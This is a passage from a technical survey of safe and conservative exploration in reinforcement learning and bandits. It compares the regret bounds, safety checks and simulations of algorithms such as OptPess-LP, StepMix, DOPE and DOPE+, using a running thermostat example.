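| Reward lost while only the baseline runs | H⁵S³A / min(ξ, ξ²) |
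| Reward of π\* minus the optimistic reward of the chosen policy | 0 |
| Optimistic reward of the chosen policy minus its true reward | (H³/ξ)√(S³AK) + H⁵S³A/ξ |

The bound in the first row is the length of the opening phase times H, the largest possible loss in one episode. The mixture argument gives the zero in the second row. For the third row, the counting argument gives a sum of radii of order H√(SAK). Multiplying this sum by α_r, which is of order SH²/ξ, gives the leading term.

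The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, OptPess-LP never runs a policy that breaks the limit and has regret of order

(H³/ξ)√(S³AK) + H⁵S³A / min(ξ, ξ²),

up to logarithms.

In the small problem with a margin of 0.5, the bound falls below the trivial bound of 3K only after about 530,000 episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound shows that safe learning is possible at the √K rate, but it is too loose to be much use for ten years of daily heating, which is only about 3,650 episodes.

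### C-UCRL and known transitions

A year before OptPess-LP, Zheng and Ratliff (2020) combined optimistic reward estimates with pessimistic cost estimates in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, C-UCRL, is given the transition probabilities and learns only the rewards and costs. They give the example of a Mars rover that can predict where it will move but not how dangerous the ground is there. The process is not divided into episodes, and the limits apply to long-run average costs.

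The safety check is much simpler when the transitions are known. The program can compute exactly how often a policy visits each state, so the policy's pessimistic cost is the sum of the upper bounds on the costs, weighted by these frequencies. No factor of HS is needed to cover errors in the transition probabilities, and the safety proof again takes only a few lines.

C-UCRL uses its baseline differently from OptPess-LP. In episode k, it runs the baseline for h steps and then the policy from its linear program for (k − 1)h steps, so the baseline's share of the time shrinks as 1/k. The baseline is there to keep collecting data everywhere, so the regret proof requires it to take every action in every state with positive probability. This is a demanding requirement when some actions may do damage. Efroni and colleagues considered the approach impractical because of its strong assumptions, including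 that the learner can reach every state.

Because of this forced exploration, C-UCRL does not need an enlarged reward bonus. Zheng and Ratliff also consider mixtures of the baseline and the best policy, but use them to directly bound the reward lost by using pessimistic costs. This loss shrinks as the confidence intervals narrow, and the baseline's visits narrow all of them, whether or not the chosen policy is optimistic.

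The drawback is higher regret, of order T^(3/4) after T steps. The proof relies on the number of visits made by the baseline, which grows in proportion to the episode number k. The error per step in episode k is therefore about 1/√k. The episode has kh steps, so its regret is of order √k. Over K episodes, this adds up to order K^(3/2), which is order T^(3/4) because T grows as K². Liu and colleagues achieve a square-root rate by also counting the visits made by the policies that the learner chooses.

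C-UCRL's analysis assumes that the linear program has a solution in every episode, but at the start of the run the cost estimates may be too high for any policy to pass the check. In practice, Zheng and Ratliff run the baseline until the baseline itself passes. OptPess-LP makes this an explicit rule for its opening phase, and the length of that phase has a proven limit.

Zheng and Ratliff tested C-UCRL on a bandit with two arms, where the best policy plays the more rewarding arm 75 per cent of the time and a higher share would break the limit. The algorithm started from a baseline that chose between the arms at random, and its average use of the more rewarding arm never exceeded 75 per cent.

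### When the limit itself is unknown

So far we have assumed that the owner knows the limit. Zuo and He (2025) drop this assumption in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*. Their examples include a self-driving car in a country with unfamiliar traffic laws and a clinical trial of a new drug whose safe dose is unknown. At each step, the learner receives a noisy reading of the limit along with the reward and the constrained quantity.

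Their algorithm, SPOT, averages the readings from a window of recent episodes. The window covers a fixed fraction γ of the run so far, so it keeps growing but drops the oldest readings. After N readings in the window, the confidence radius for a limit between 0 and H is

ζ = 2H √( ln(mSAHT/δ) / N ),

or H if that is smaller, where m is the number of constraints and T the number of episodes. The choice of γ is a compromise: a small window adapts faster to change but contains fewer readings. The theorem behind this radius compares the average with a fixed expected limit, so it does not say how far the estimate lags behind a limit that moves.

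The constraint in SPOT is a floor. A higher floor is harder to meet, so the pessimistic estimate is the average plus ζ and the optimistic estimate is the average minus ζ. If the floor on daily comfort is estimated from the readings to lie between 18 and 21, the pessimistic version uses 21 and the optimistic version uses 18. For a ceiling on discomfort, the signs of ζ would be reversed.

Neither version guarantees zero violation. Even the pessimistic version uses optimistic estimates of reward and comfort, and is pessimistic only about the threshold. SPOT applies a penalty for falling short of the floor, raises the penalty when the estimated comfort is too low, and gradually adjusts the policy in response. It does not check each policy before running it. Zuo and He prove that the total violation is at most of order √T in both versions. Their measure lets surpluses offset shortfalls, so a very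 warm day can cancel a cold one.

Zuo and He describe a trade-off in which the pessimistic version violates the constraint less and the optimistic version earns more reward. Their theorems support the claim about reward better than the claim about violations. The pessimistic threshold adds a factor of √(SA/γ) to one term of the regret bound. The violation bounds are much closer. With a single constraint, and ignoring factors that depend on the safety margin, they differ mainly by a term of order H²√T in favour of the pessimistic version. These are also upper bounds, so they cannot show which version violates the constraint less in a given problem. Zuo and He suggest a weighted average of the two thresholds as a compromise, but they prove results only for the two extremes.

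If the ceiling were unknown, OptPess-LP would have to compare the upper bound on a policy's cost with the lower bound on the ceiling to keep its guarantee. A policy whose cost lies between 3.0 and 3.6 would fail if the ceiling could be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.5, even though the policy is probably safe. The opening phase would last longer, because the baseline would have to pass the same stricter test. The owner would also need some reason to believe that the baseline meets a limit whose value is unknown.

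## How does an algorithm explore while staying close to an existing policy's performance?

OptPess-LP limits a cost that is separate from the reward. Many users have a simpler requirement, called *conservative exploration*: they already have a working policy and will let an algorithm experiment as long as it does not do much worse. The safety limit is then a floor γ on the reward itself, so the algorithm computes upper and lower bounds on the same quantity. It uses the upper bound to propose a policy and the lower bound to check whether it may run that policy.

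### Saving credit for later

Wu and colleagues express their company's limit on lost revenue as a rule about running totals. Let μ₀ be the expected reward of the default option and α the fraction that the owner is willing to lose. After every round t, the total expected reward so far must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t. The *budget* is the amount by which the total exceeds this requirement:

budget = Σ μ(option played in round s) − (1 − α)μ₀t, summed over s = 1, …, t.

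Suppose the old timer earns 0.6 points of comfort a night and α = 0.1. The requirement grows by 0.54 points a night, so each night on the timer adds 0.06 to the budget. An untested schedule might earn nothing and use up 0.54 in one night, which takes nine nights on the timer to build up. A schedule with a lower bound of 0.45 points a night would use up at most 0.09, which takes a night and a half to build up.

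In each round, the Conservative UCB algorithm proposes the option with the highest upper bound. It then sums the lower bounds of the options played in all earlier rounds and of the proposed option, and subtracts the requirement. If the result is at least zero, it plays the proposed option. Otherwise, it plays the default. The sum uses the latest lower bounds even for old rounds, so the provable budget may rise as the confidence intervals narrow.

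A more obvious method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays the default until the budget could cover the worst total loss of an ordinary UCB algorithm over the whole run. That loss grows as √n over n rounds, so a run a hundred times longer needs an opening phase about ten times longer. Conservative UCB returns to the default only when its budget runs low, and for fixed average rewards the number of rounds it spends on the default grows logarithmically with n. With M alternatives to the default, Conservative UCB's regret is of order √(nM) + M/(αμ₀), up to logarithms, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If the algorithm must also learn μ₀, one constant in the bound rises from 6 to 7.

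Other papers apply the budget less strictly. One algorithm in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) must keep its budget positive only at set checkpoints, and in simulations the budget sometimes went negative between them. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) lets the total expected shortfall against the baseline grow logarithmically over the run.

### Credit in an MDP

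Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to MDPs, where it is less obvious what to compare. No algorithm can guarantee that its actual rewards keep up with the baseline's, because even the optimal policy can fall behind through bad luck. Averaging over all the ways that the learning might have gone would remove the luck, but the program sees only one run and cannot estimate that average. Garcelon and colleagues therefore use the values of the policies that the program did run:

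V(π¹) + … + V(πᵏ) ≥ (1 − α) k V(π_b) for every episode k,

where π_b is the baseline. Before each episode, their algorithm computes an optimistic policy and a lower bound on its value. It runs the baseline instead if the total might fall short. Provided that every reward is above some positive minimum, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically with the length of the run.

Staying close to the baseline's performance is much easier in episodes, because each one starts afresh. In a process that never restarts, exploration may leave the house cold, and the baseline timer then needs hours to warm it before it earns its usual reward. Running the baseline may therefore not rebuild the budget straight away, and the bound on the time spent running it grows as √T over T steps. In a simulated stock-keeping problem with a capacity of 6 items, the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the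 best policy 0.603. Garcelon and colleagues ran their algorithm 100 times for 70,000 steps and checked the first 15,000 for violations. Their algorithm never broke the rule, whereas the unconstrained algorithm UCRL2 often did, especially when α was small.

Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, found how much regret the cumulative rule costs in an episodic MDP. As Li and colleagues report the result, the best possible regret is of order

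√(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ₀ / (κ(κ + Δ₀)),

up to logarithms. Here κ is the loss that the owner tolerates in each episode, and Δ₀ is how far the baseline falls short of the optimal policy.

### Why savings do not help when every episode must pass

After 45 nights on the timer, the budget in the example is 45 × 0.06 = 2.7. The cumulative rule then permits five nights in a row with no comfort at all, since 5 × 0.54 = 2.7, but few households would accept this.

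Li and colleagues apply the floor γ to every episode. They give the example of a robot learning to walk, where good performance in earlier episodes does not undo the damage from a fall. Some work on bandits is equally strict. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) both require each round's expected reward to be at least a fixed fraction of the baseline's.

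Under such a rule, the program can use the baseline's margin above the floor, κ = V(π_b) − γ, every night, but it cannot save unused margin for later nights. To explore, it has to use a policy that still meets the floor that night, as the coin toss between schedules A and B did.

### StepMix

StepMix, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the baseline with an optimistic policy inside each episode. It needs the baseline policy and the floor, but not the baseline's value. It also assumes that the rewards are known, so only the transition probabilities are uncertain. Each episode proceeds as follows:

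1. The program updates its visit counts n and its estimated transition probabilities P̂.
2. It works backwards through the episode and picks the action with the highest upper bound in every state. This gives the optimistic policy.
3. It builds H + 1 candidates. Candidate h follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy after that, so candidate 0 is the optimistic policy and candidate H is the baseline.
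4. It computes a lower bound L on the value of each candidate.
5. It finds the smallest h whose lower bound is at least γ. If this is 0, it runs the optimistic policy. Otherwise it mixes candidate h with its riskier neighbour, candidate h − 1. If no candidate passes, it runs the baseline.

Take a day with three steps and a floor of 2.0 on expected reward. "Timer" is the baseline and "new" is the optimistic policy.

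| Candidate | Morning | Afternoon | Evening | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | new | new | new | 1.10 | 2.90 |
| 1 | timer | new | new | 1.55 | 2.75 |
| 2 | timer | timer | new | 2.15 | 2.60 |
| 3 | timer | timer | timer | 2.30 | 2.45 |

Candidate 2 is the first to pass. The weight on candidate 1 is

ρ = (L₂ − γ) / (L₂ − L₁) = (2.15 − 2.0) / (2.15 − 1.55) = 0.25.

The program therefore uses the timer in the morning and the new policy in the evening. In the afternoon it follows the new policy with probability 0.25 and the timer otherwise. The lower bound for the whole day is 0.75 × 2.15 + 0.25 × 1.55 = 2.0, which equals the floor. The same rule was used for the two schedules in the opening example. As the bounds tighten, candidates with fewer baseline steps begin to meet the floor, and the program uses the new policy for more of the day.

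StepMix uses the candidates' upper bounds to compute their lower bounds, not to rank the candidates. It needs the upper bounds only because the formula for the lower bound includes the width of the interval at later steps.

#### Why the two candidates differ at one step

Mixing policies step by step does not in general average their values. Suppose the house needs exactly one hour of heating between 6 and 8 a.m. One policy heats in the first hour, the other heats in the second, and each earns a reward of 1. A program that tosses a fair coin each hour to choose which policy to follow heats for exactly one hour on only half of all days, so its expected reward is 0.5, not 1.

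Neighbouring candidates differ at a single step, so there is only one coin toss and this problem cannot arise. Li and colleagues prove that the mixture's visit probabilities and value are then weighted averages of the two candidates' visit probabilities and values. On the good event, the true value of the mixture is therefore at least the weighted average of the lower bounds, which is γ. The only remaining step in the safety proof is to show that the lower bounds are valid.

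#### Anchor policies and unequal bonuses

The lower bounds of Dann and colleagues are anchored to the optimal value, so they are narrow only if the algorithm's policy is close to optimal. StepMix may run something close to the existing policy for a long time, and if that policy is far from optimal, the bounds will stay wide.

Li and colleagues therefore use H + 1 fixed reference points. *Anchor policy* h follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimal policy after that. The program cannot compute these policies, but they don't depend on its data, so the usual concentration inequalities apply to their values. Covering all of them only divides part of δ into H + 1 shares. Candidate h is the optimistic version of anchor h, and on the good event

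L(candidate h) ≤ V(candidate h) ≤ V(anchor h) ≤ U(candidate h).

The middle inequality holds because, after h steps on the baseline, no policy does better than the optimal one. The last holds because the candidate takes the actions with the highest upper bounds from then on. The argument works because the floor applies to the same reward that the program maximises. If the floor applied to a separate cost function, the optimal policy would not limit the candidate's value in this way.

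The upper and lower values of an action a in state s are

U_h(s, a) = r + Σ P̂ U_{h+1} + 3√(σ²β\*/n) + 14H²β/n + (1/H) Σ P̂ (U_{h+1} − L_{h+1}),

L_h(s, a) = r + Σ P̂ L_{h+1} − 3√(σ²β\*/n) − 22H²β/n − (2/H) Σ P̂ (U_{h+1} − L_{h+1}),

where σ² is the variance of U_{h+1} under P̂, and β\* and β are logarithmic factors. The program cuts U off at H and L at 0.

The lower bound needs a larger bonus than the upper bound because it has an additional source of error. The upper bound's bonus only covers the error in the anchor's average value at the next step, which takes the first two bonus terms and 1/H of the gap. The lower bound's bonus also covers the difference between the anchor's value and the lower bound at the next step. This adds 8H²β/n and another 1/H of the gap, which raises the coefficient of H²β/n from 14 to 22 and the coefficient of the gap from 1/H to 2/H.

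Unlike β\*, β grows with the number of states. For the small problem with S = 5, A = 5, H = 3, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, β\* is about 22 and β is about 71. After 10,000 visits, the terms with coefficients 14 and 22 are still 0.90 and 1.41, although the reward of one step cannot exceed 1. However, these terms shrink as 1/n, much faster than OptPess-LP's bonuses.

This difference matters early in the run. One example is the small problem with a million episodes, a margin of 0.5 and a baseline that always passes through the same three combinations of state, action and step. The baseline's lower bound reaches the floor after about 275,000 episodes, whereas the opening phase of OptPess-LP lasts about 940,000. Some of this gap arises because OptPess-LP also waits until half of the margin is free.

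#### How long the baseline stays in use

The number of episodes in which StepMix runs anything other than the optimistic policy has a limit that grows only logarithmically with K. In each of these episodes, the lower bound on the policy's value is at most γ. The matching mixture of anchors is worth at least as much as the baseline, which is γ + κ. The gap between the two is therefore at least κ, and over N such episodes the gaps add up to at least Nκ. The counting argument also limits their sum, so that up to logarithms

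Nκ ≤ √(H³SAN) + H³S²A.

Solving for N gives a number of order H³SA(1/κ² + S/κ). In all other episodes the program runs the optimistic policy, so the full regret bound is of order

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ₀(1/κ² + S/κ).

Unlike in OptPess-LP, the safety margin does not multiply the √K term. If γ = 0, every policy passes and the last term disappears.

Li and colleagues say that the part of this bound due to safety is within a constant factor of the best possible for the weaker cumulative rule. This is accurate when Δ₀ is not much larger than κ and there are few states. Even without the term S/κ, that part is larger than the best possible by a factor of 1 + Δ₀/κ. With a baseline 0.5 below the optimum and a margin of 0.1, the factor is 6, and it grows without limit as the margin shrinks.

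The constants in the proof are also too large for the bound on N to give a useful estimate of how long the algorithm stays near the baseline. The bound contains 4608e²⁶, and for the small problem with a margin of 0.5 it allows more than 10²⁰ episodes. It does show that the time spent near the baseline grows slowly with K.

### EpsMix: one draw per episode

EpsMix, from the same paper, skips the intermediate candidates. It mixes only the optimistic policy and the baseline, and draws one of them at the start of the episode. In the example, the optimistic policy gets a probability of

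(2.30 − 2.0) / (2.30 − 1.10) = 0.25.

The new policy runs all day on a quarter of days, and the timer runs on the rest. The average over the draw meets the floor, since 0.25 × 1.10 + 0.75 × 2.30 = 2.0. But the guarantee covers only this average. On days when the program draws the new policy, the expected reward is guaranteed only to be at least 1.10.

Li and colleagues call EpsMix less conservative for this reason. The two algorithms differ in degree, because StepMix also involves a coin toss. An episode reaches the afternoon only once, so StepMix could toss its coin at breakfast without changing anything. On the quarter of days when the coin selects candidate 1, the guaranteed value is 1.55, which is also below the floor.

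The two algorithms have the same regret bound, but they collect different data. In the example, StepMix tries the new policy every evening, on a quarter of afternoons and never in the morning. EpsMix tries it at all three times on a quarter of days. EpsMix converged slightly faster in simulations, which may be partly because it gets data on the first steps of an episode sooner.

### Learning the baseline from records

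An owner may have logs from a safe policy without having the policy itself, for example if a previous tenant set the heating by hand. Li and colleagues first extract a baseline policy from the logs and then give it to StepMix or EpsMix.

The learned policy comes from VI-LCB, an offline algorithm from 2021 that works backwards through the episode and picks the action with the highest *lower* bound in each state. Actions that are rare in the records have low lower bounds, so the learned policy tends to avoid them. The records therefore need to cover only what the old policy did.

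The algorithm divides the n recorded episodes into H parts and uses a separate part for each step. Because the estimated value of the later steps then comes from different data, Hoeffding's inequality applies without a factor of √S. However, the algorithm has only n/H episodes to learn from at each step.

If μ is the recorded policy, the learned policy π̂ satisfies, with high probability,

V(μ) − V(π̂) ≤ 2cι √(H⁵SA/n),

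where ι is a logarithm and c a constant that the theorem does not specify. The learned policy should keep at least half of the recorded policy's margin above the floor, which requires

n ≥ 16c²ι²H⁵SA / (V(μ) − γ)².

Halving the margin quadruples the amount of data needed. In the small problem with a margin of 0.5, H⁵SA divided by the squared margin is 24,300. Multiplying this by 16ι² gives about 25 million episodes, which must still be multiplied by c². For the thermostat with 20 states, 3 actions and 24 hours, H⁵SA alone is about 478 million days.

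With enough data, StepMix keeps its guarantee with probability at least 1 − δ, with half of the allowed failure probability δ assigned to the offline stage. The owner still has to know that the recorded policy met the performance floor.

### What happened in simulations

Li and colleagues tested the algorithms on random problems with 5 states, 5 actions and 3 steps, and averaged 10 runs of each. The baseline favoured actions with a high optimal value but chose every action with some probability. StepMix and EpsMix followed the baseline at first, then converged to the optimal policy without falling below the performance floor. BPI-UCBVI, an algorithm without a safety check, also converged but fell below the floor in early episodes. A higher floor delayed convergence, and a better baseline improved rewards throughout.

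The next experiment replaced the baseline with one learned from records, using 5,000 episodes from one recorded policy and 8,000 from a better one, with a floor of 2.2. Performance barely changed. These data sets are far smaller than the theorem requires, which suggests that the theorem is very pessimistic for problems of this size.

A second experiment compared StepMix and EpsMix with OptPess-LP and DOPE, two algorithms designed to keep cost below a limit. To apply the same constraint to all four, Li and colleagues defined the cost of a step as 1 minus its reward and set the limit at H − γ. The problem had 4 states, 2 actions and 3 steps, and they again ran each algorithm 10 times.

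| Algorithm | When it left the baseline | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| DOPE | first | higher than StepMix and EpsMix |
| StepMix, EpsMix | after DOPE | lowest |
| OptPess-LP | never | grew linearly |

None of the four algorithms fell below the performance floor. OptPess-LP's result is consistent with its large bonuses, which have a multiplier of 1 + HS = 13 even in this small problem. DOPE left the baseline early, but the policies it then explored earned less, which shows that leaving early is not enough.

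These experiments tested StepMix under favourable conditions. The baseline was built from the true optimal values, which no owner would have. It also tried every action occasionally, so it gathered data about alternatives at no extra risk. An old timer that always does the same thing at 6 p.m. gathers no such data. StepMix does not need a baseline that explores, but the simulations do not show how much longer it takes without one.

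### Comparing with a baseline whose value is uncertain

StepMix compares the lower bound on each candidate policy's expected return with a fixed number. A user might instead require at least 95 per cent of the baseline policy's expected return, without knowing what that return is. The cautious approach is to compare the candidate's lower bound with 95 per cent of the baseline's upper bound, but this can count the same uncertainty twice.

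Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, illustrates this with two identical actions. Suppose the data place the reward of both between 0.5 and 0.7. The separate comparison gives

0.5 − 0.95 × 0.7 = −0.165,

so the candidate fails, although it is the same as the baseline. If the common reward is μ, the true difference is μ − 0.95μ = 0.05μ, which is at least 0.025. The candidate should pass.

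Cheng therefore bounds the difference directly. In a linear bandit, each action a has a list of features x(a), and its expected reward is the product of these features with an unknown list of weights θ. Write b for the baseline action and z = x(a) − (1 − α)x(b). The two lower bounds on the difference are

direct: z·θ̂ − β‖z‖,

separate: z·θ̂ − β( ‖x(a)‖ + (1 − α)‖x(b)‖ ).

Here θ̂ is the estimate of the weights, β is a confidence radius, and ‖·‖ measures how much uncertainty the data leave about a given combination of features. By the triangle inequality, the direct bound is never lower than the separate one. It improves most on the separate bound when the two actions share features. If two heating schedules differ only after 10 p.m., uncertainty about how well the walls keep in heat during the day affects both and largely cancels in the comparison.

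Cheng's safety rule is cumulative, so the program keeps a running budget. The basic version adds each round's lower bound and never revises it, so cautious early bounds stay in the budget permanently. A second version, called refresh, also re-evaluates the whole history with current data and keeps the higher of the two totals. It needs both totals because a new confidence set does not always lie inside the old one.

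In simulations with 5 features and 32 candidates per round, the program started with 20 past observations and then made 200 decisions. Cheng averaged 256 runs with α = 0.05 and counted how often the program fell back on the baseline.

| Method | Varied past data | Past data from the baseline only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Direct bound on the difference | 19.4% | 91.8% |
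| Direct bound with refresh | 0.5% | 12.1% |

With varied data, most of the improvement came from bounding the difference. When the program re-evaluated the history but kept separate bounds, it still followed the baseline in about 82 per cent of rounds. When the past data came only from the baseline, bounding the difference helped little by itself. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) explains that such data are of limited use because they may determine the weights well only for the combinations of features that the baseline uses. Re-evaluating the history helped here because it stopped early caution from permanently reducing the budget.

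No method with a safety check broke the rule in any run. LinUCB, which has no check, broke it in 16.4 per cent of runs with baseline-only data. The simulated rewards were exactly linear, with fixed weights and a known noise level, so the results do not show how the method performs when these assumptions fail.

The same double counting would arise in an MDP whose performance floor is set relative to an unknown baseline. A StepMix candidate that follows the timer until the evening has the same expected reward as the timer up to then, so the reward from those hours should cancel when the two are compared. Cheng's proof covers only linear bandits, and an MDP version would also have to handle errors in the estimated transition probabilities.

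## How much reward does the safety check cost, and can the cost be avoided?

StepMix and OptPess-LP both keep every episode's policy within the limit with high probability, but StepMix has a much smaller regret bound. The table compares them with the best possible rate without a constraint, two later algorithms for cost limits (DOPE and DOPE+), and OptCMDP. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) develops DOPE+ from DOPE. OptCMDP, by Efroni and colleagues, may exceed the limit while it learns.

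| Algorithm | Safety rule | Known in advance | Regret, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | none | nothing | √(H³SAK) |
| StepMix | reward floor in every episode | baseline, rewards | √(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ₀(1/κ² + S/κ) |
| OptCMDP | cost ceiling, with a total excess of order H²S√(AK) | nothing | H²S√(AK) |
| OptPess-LP | cost ceiling in every episode | baseline and its cost | (H³/ξ)√(S³AK) + H⁵S³A/min(ξ, ξ²) |
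| DOPE | cost ceiling in every episode | baseline and its cost | (H³/ξ)S√(AK) |
| DOPE+ | cost ceiling in every episode | baseline and its cost | (H^(5/2)/ξ)S√(AK) + H⁵S³A/ξ² |

The baseline's safety margin is ξ under a cost ceiling and κ under a reward floor, and Δ₀ is how far the baseline falls short of the optimal policy.

For the thermostat with 20 states, 24 hours and a margin of 1, the leading term of the upper bound on loss is about 2,350 times the unconstrained rate for OptPess-LP, about 530 times for DOPE and about 110 times for DOPE+. For StepMix, it equals the unconstrained rate. These ratios compare upper bounds, so the real losses may be much smaller.

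The entry for DOPE looks simpler than the others because its theorem omits terms that do not grow with K. The proof includes one such term, of order H⁹S⁴A/ξ². In the small problem with 5 states, 5 actions, 3 steps and a margin of 0.5, the leading term exceeds this constant term only after about 170 billion episodes.

### How DOPE saves a factor of √S

To allow for errors in the transition probabilities, OptPess-LP adds HSβ to every cost. This treats all S next states alike, whether a transition is common or never happens. DOPE gives each next state its own Bernstein-type radius,

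β_p(s′) = √( 4P̂(1 − P̂)L / n ) + 14L/(3n), with L = log(2SAHK/δ),

and adds H times the sum of these radii. The estimated probabilities sum to one, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of √P̂ over the next states is at most √S. The corresponding sum in OptPess-LP is S.

In the small problem with 10,000 episodes, OptPess-LP adds 0.69 for the transitions after 10,000 visits. DOPE adds 0.62 if the five next states are equally likely, and 0.12 if the action always leads to the same state. With so few states, most of DOPE's improvement over OptPess-LP comes from predictable transitions.

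DOPE also chooses its policy differently. Its extended linear program searches over pairs of a policy and a model for the one with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost meets the limit, and DOPE runs the policy from that pair. This is the "double optimism" in its name. The chosen model's transition probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to two radii, but these differences sum to zero, so a bonus of H times the sum of the radii is still enough.

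DOPE's reward bonus, like OptPess-LP's, is about H/ξ times as large as its cost bonus, so the leading term of its regret bound still contains a factor of 1/ξ.

Yu and colleagues found a gap in DOPE's proof. DOPE runs the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, of order H⁴S²A/ξ², and then assumes that the linear program always has a solution. That assumption requires bonuses that never grow, but DOPE's bonus can grow when an action leads to some state for the first time, because P̂ for that state rises from zero. Yu and colleagues repair the proof by replacing the sum of radii with an upper bound that depends only on the number of visits. The repaired bonus has the same order but is no longer smaller when transitions are predictable. With their factor of 2H, it is 1.3 in the small problem after 10,000 visits, almost twice the bonus of OptPess-LP.

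### DOPE's experiments

*DOPE* reports simulations of three problems, averaged over 20 runs each. In the simplest, three states form a circle, and at each of six steps the program either moves to the next state or stays. Staying earns a reward equal to the state's number but costs 1, and the limit on expected cost is 3. (The paper describes the reward as something to minimise, but then the best policy would be never to stay.) In another problem, a video player should keep its buffer of up to 20 packets from running empty while using a fast connection for no more than five of ten steps on average. In the third, a shop that can store six items tries to maximise a week's revenue under a limit on purchase and storage costs.

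DOPE's regret grew linearly while it ran the baseline and then slowed to the expected √K rate. OptPess-LP stayed with the baseline much longer, and in the video and shop problems its regret was still growing linearly after DOPE's had slowed. Neither algorithm broke the limit. OptCMDP had lower regret than DOPE in the video and shop problems, but it broke the limit.

The transitions in the circle are deterministic, which is the best case for DOPE's bonus. The baseline was also unusually good. It was the optimal policy for a stricter limit, between a tenth and a fifth of the real one, and computing it requires the true model.

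The paper also compares baselines and finds that less cautious ones lead to somewhat lower regret. A less cautious baseline has a smaller margin, so the 1/ξ in the bound would suggest higher regret. One likely reason is that such a baseline earns more reward in the episodes where the program depends on it, while the regret proof assumes the largest possible loss in each of them.

### How DOPE+ saves a factor of √H

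DOPE allows for a later cost of H at every step, but later cost, like later reward, cannot vary that much at every step. The errors in the estimated transition probabilities sum to zero, so Yu and colleagues can subtract the average later cost before bounding the effect of these errors. The resulting error at one step is at most of order σ√(SL/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the later cost. By the law of total variance, the values of σ² add up to at most 2H² over an episode, whereas bounding each one by H² gives a total of H³.

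The program cannot put σ into its bonus directly, because σ depends on the policy and the program has not chosen one yet. Li and colleagues point out that variance-based confidence sets would also stop the search from being a linear program. The inequality

σx ≤ aσ² + x²/(4a), for any a > 0,

offers a way round this. Over an episode the terms aσ² add up to at most 2aH², so a fixed amount of 2aH per step covers them for every policy. The other term depends only on the number of visits. The bonus in DOPE+ has parts of both kinds:

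8√H ε + 4S√(HA/K) + ( 2√(HK/A) log(HSAK/δ) + η ) / n,

where ε is the repaired sum of radii and η is a large constant. The coefficient of ε falls from 2H to 8√H, which saves a factor of √H in the regret bound.

This is an improvement only for episodes with H above 16, where 8√H is less than 2H. The fixed part is also a problem in short runs, because it adds 4HS√(HA/K) to every policy's pessimistic cost over an episode. The proof that the baseline passes the check works only if this amount is below ξ. In the small problem with a margin of 0.5, that requires at least 216,000 episodes. For the thermostat with a margin of 1, it requires about 265 million days.

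Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a modified version of the three-state problem, with 30 steps per episode and 200,000 episodes. Over five runs, DOPE+ had lower regret and neither algorithm broke the limit. However, η contains 10⁴H²S² times a squared logarithm. With that constant, the bonus would still exceed 100,000 per step after 200,000 visits, and no policy would pass the check. The simulations presumably used much smaller constants, so they test the idea behind the bonus more than the exact bonus in the theorem.

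The leading term of DOPE+'s regret bound exceeds the unconstrained rate by a factor of H√S/ξ. If the margin ξ grows in proportion to the episode length H, this factor grows only with √S. In the thermostat example, the ceiling is 4, so ξ is at most 4 and H/ξ is at least 6.

### Why a cost limit keeps costing reward

The factor 1/ξ multiplies √K in all three algorithms that never break a cost limit. In StepMix, the margin appears only in a term that does not grow with √K. The difference comes from where the best policy lies relative to the limit.

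Suppose the old timer has a margin of 1 and the best permitted policy earns 2 more per day. After k days, the program has estimated the best policy's relevant total to within 20/√k, and it has the timer's exact total. Each day it mixes the two policies, giving the best policy the largest share that passes the safety check.

Under a reward floor, the best policy's reward is 3 above the floor, because the timer's reward is already 1 above it. Under a cost ceiling, suppose the best policy's cost equals the ceiling.

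| Days of data | Uncertainty | Share under the floor | Daily loss | Share under the ceiling | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 50% | 1.00 | 20% | 1.60 |
| 100 | 2 | 100% | 0 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 400 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 100% | 0 | 83% | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 100% | 0 | 98% | 0.04 |

Under the floor, the check stops reducing reward after 45 days, when the uncertainty falls below 3. With a margin of 0.5 instead of 1, this would take 64 days. Under the ceiling, the best policy never passes the check on its own. When the uncertainty is x, its permitted share is ξ/(ξ + x), so the daily loss is about 2x/ξ once x is small. Since x shrinks as 1/√k, where k is the day, the total loss over K days is of order √K/ξ, and halving the margin ξ doubles it.

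A cost limit does not always have this effect. If the best policy's cost is below the limit by some fixed amount, the program eventually certifies that policy, as it does under a floor.

### What no safe algorithm can avoid

The regret lower bound of order √(H³SAK) for unconstrained problems also applies to constrained ones, because every cost could be zero. For conservative exploration, the lower bound of Yang and colleagues adds a term that grows as the tolerated loss κ shrinks but does not depend on K. This bound also applies to problems with cost limits, since a minimum reward can be rewritten as a maximum cost. Some additional regret is therefore unavoidable under either kind of constraint.

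For bandits with a limit on each round's expected cost, Pacchiano and colleagues proved a lower bound of order

max( √(AK), 1/ξ² ).

The 1/ξ² part is larger than √(AK) only in short runs, which means the first 2,000 rounds with five arms and a margin of ξ = 0.1. In a 2025 version that Zuo and Stradi cite, the 1/ξ² part is multiplied by 1 − r, where r is the baseline's average reward, so it disappears if the baseline already earns the maximum.

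None of these bounds implies that the √K term must depend on the margin ξ. Kitamura and colleagues noted in 2025 that every existing algorithm that never breaks a cost limit had regret of order √K/ξ, and they listed whether this could be reduced to √K as an open question.

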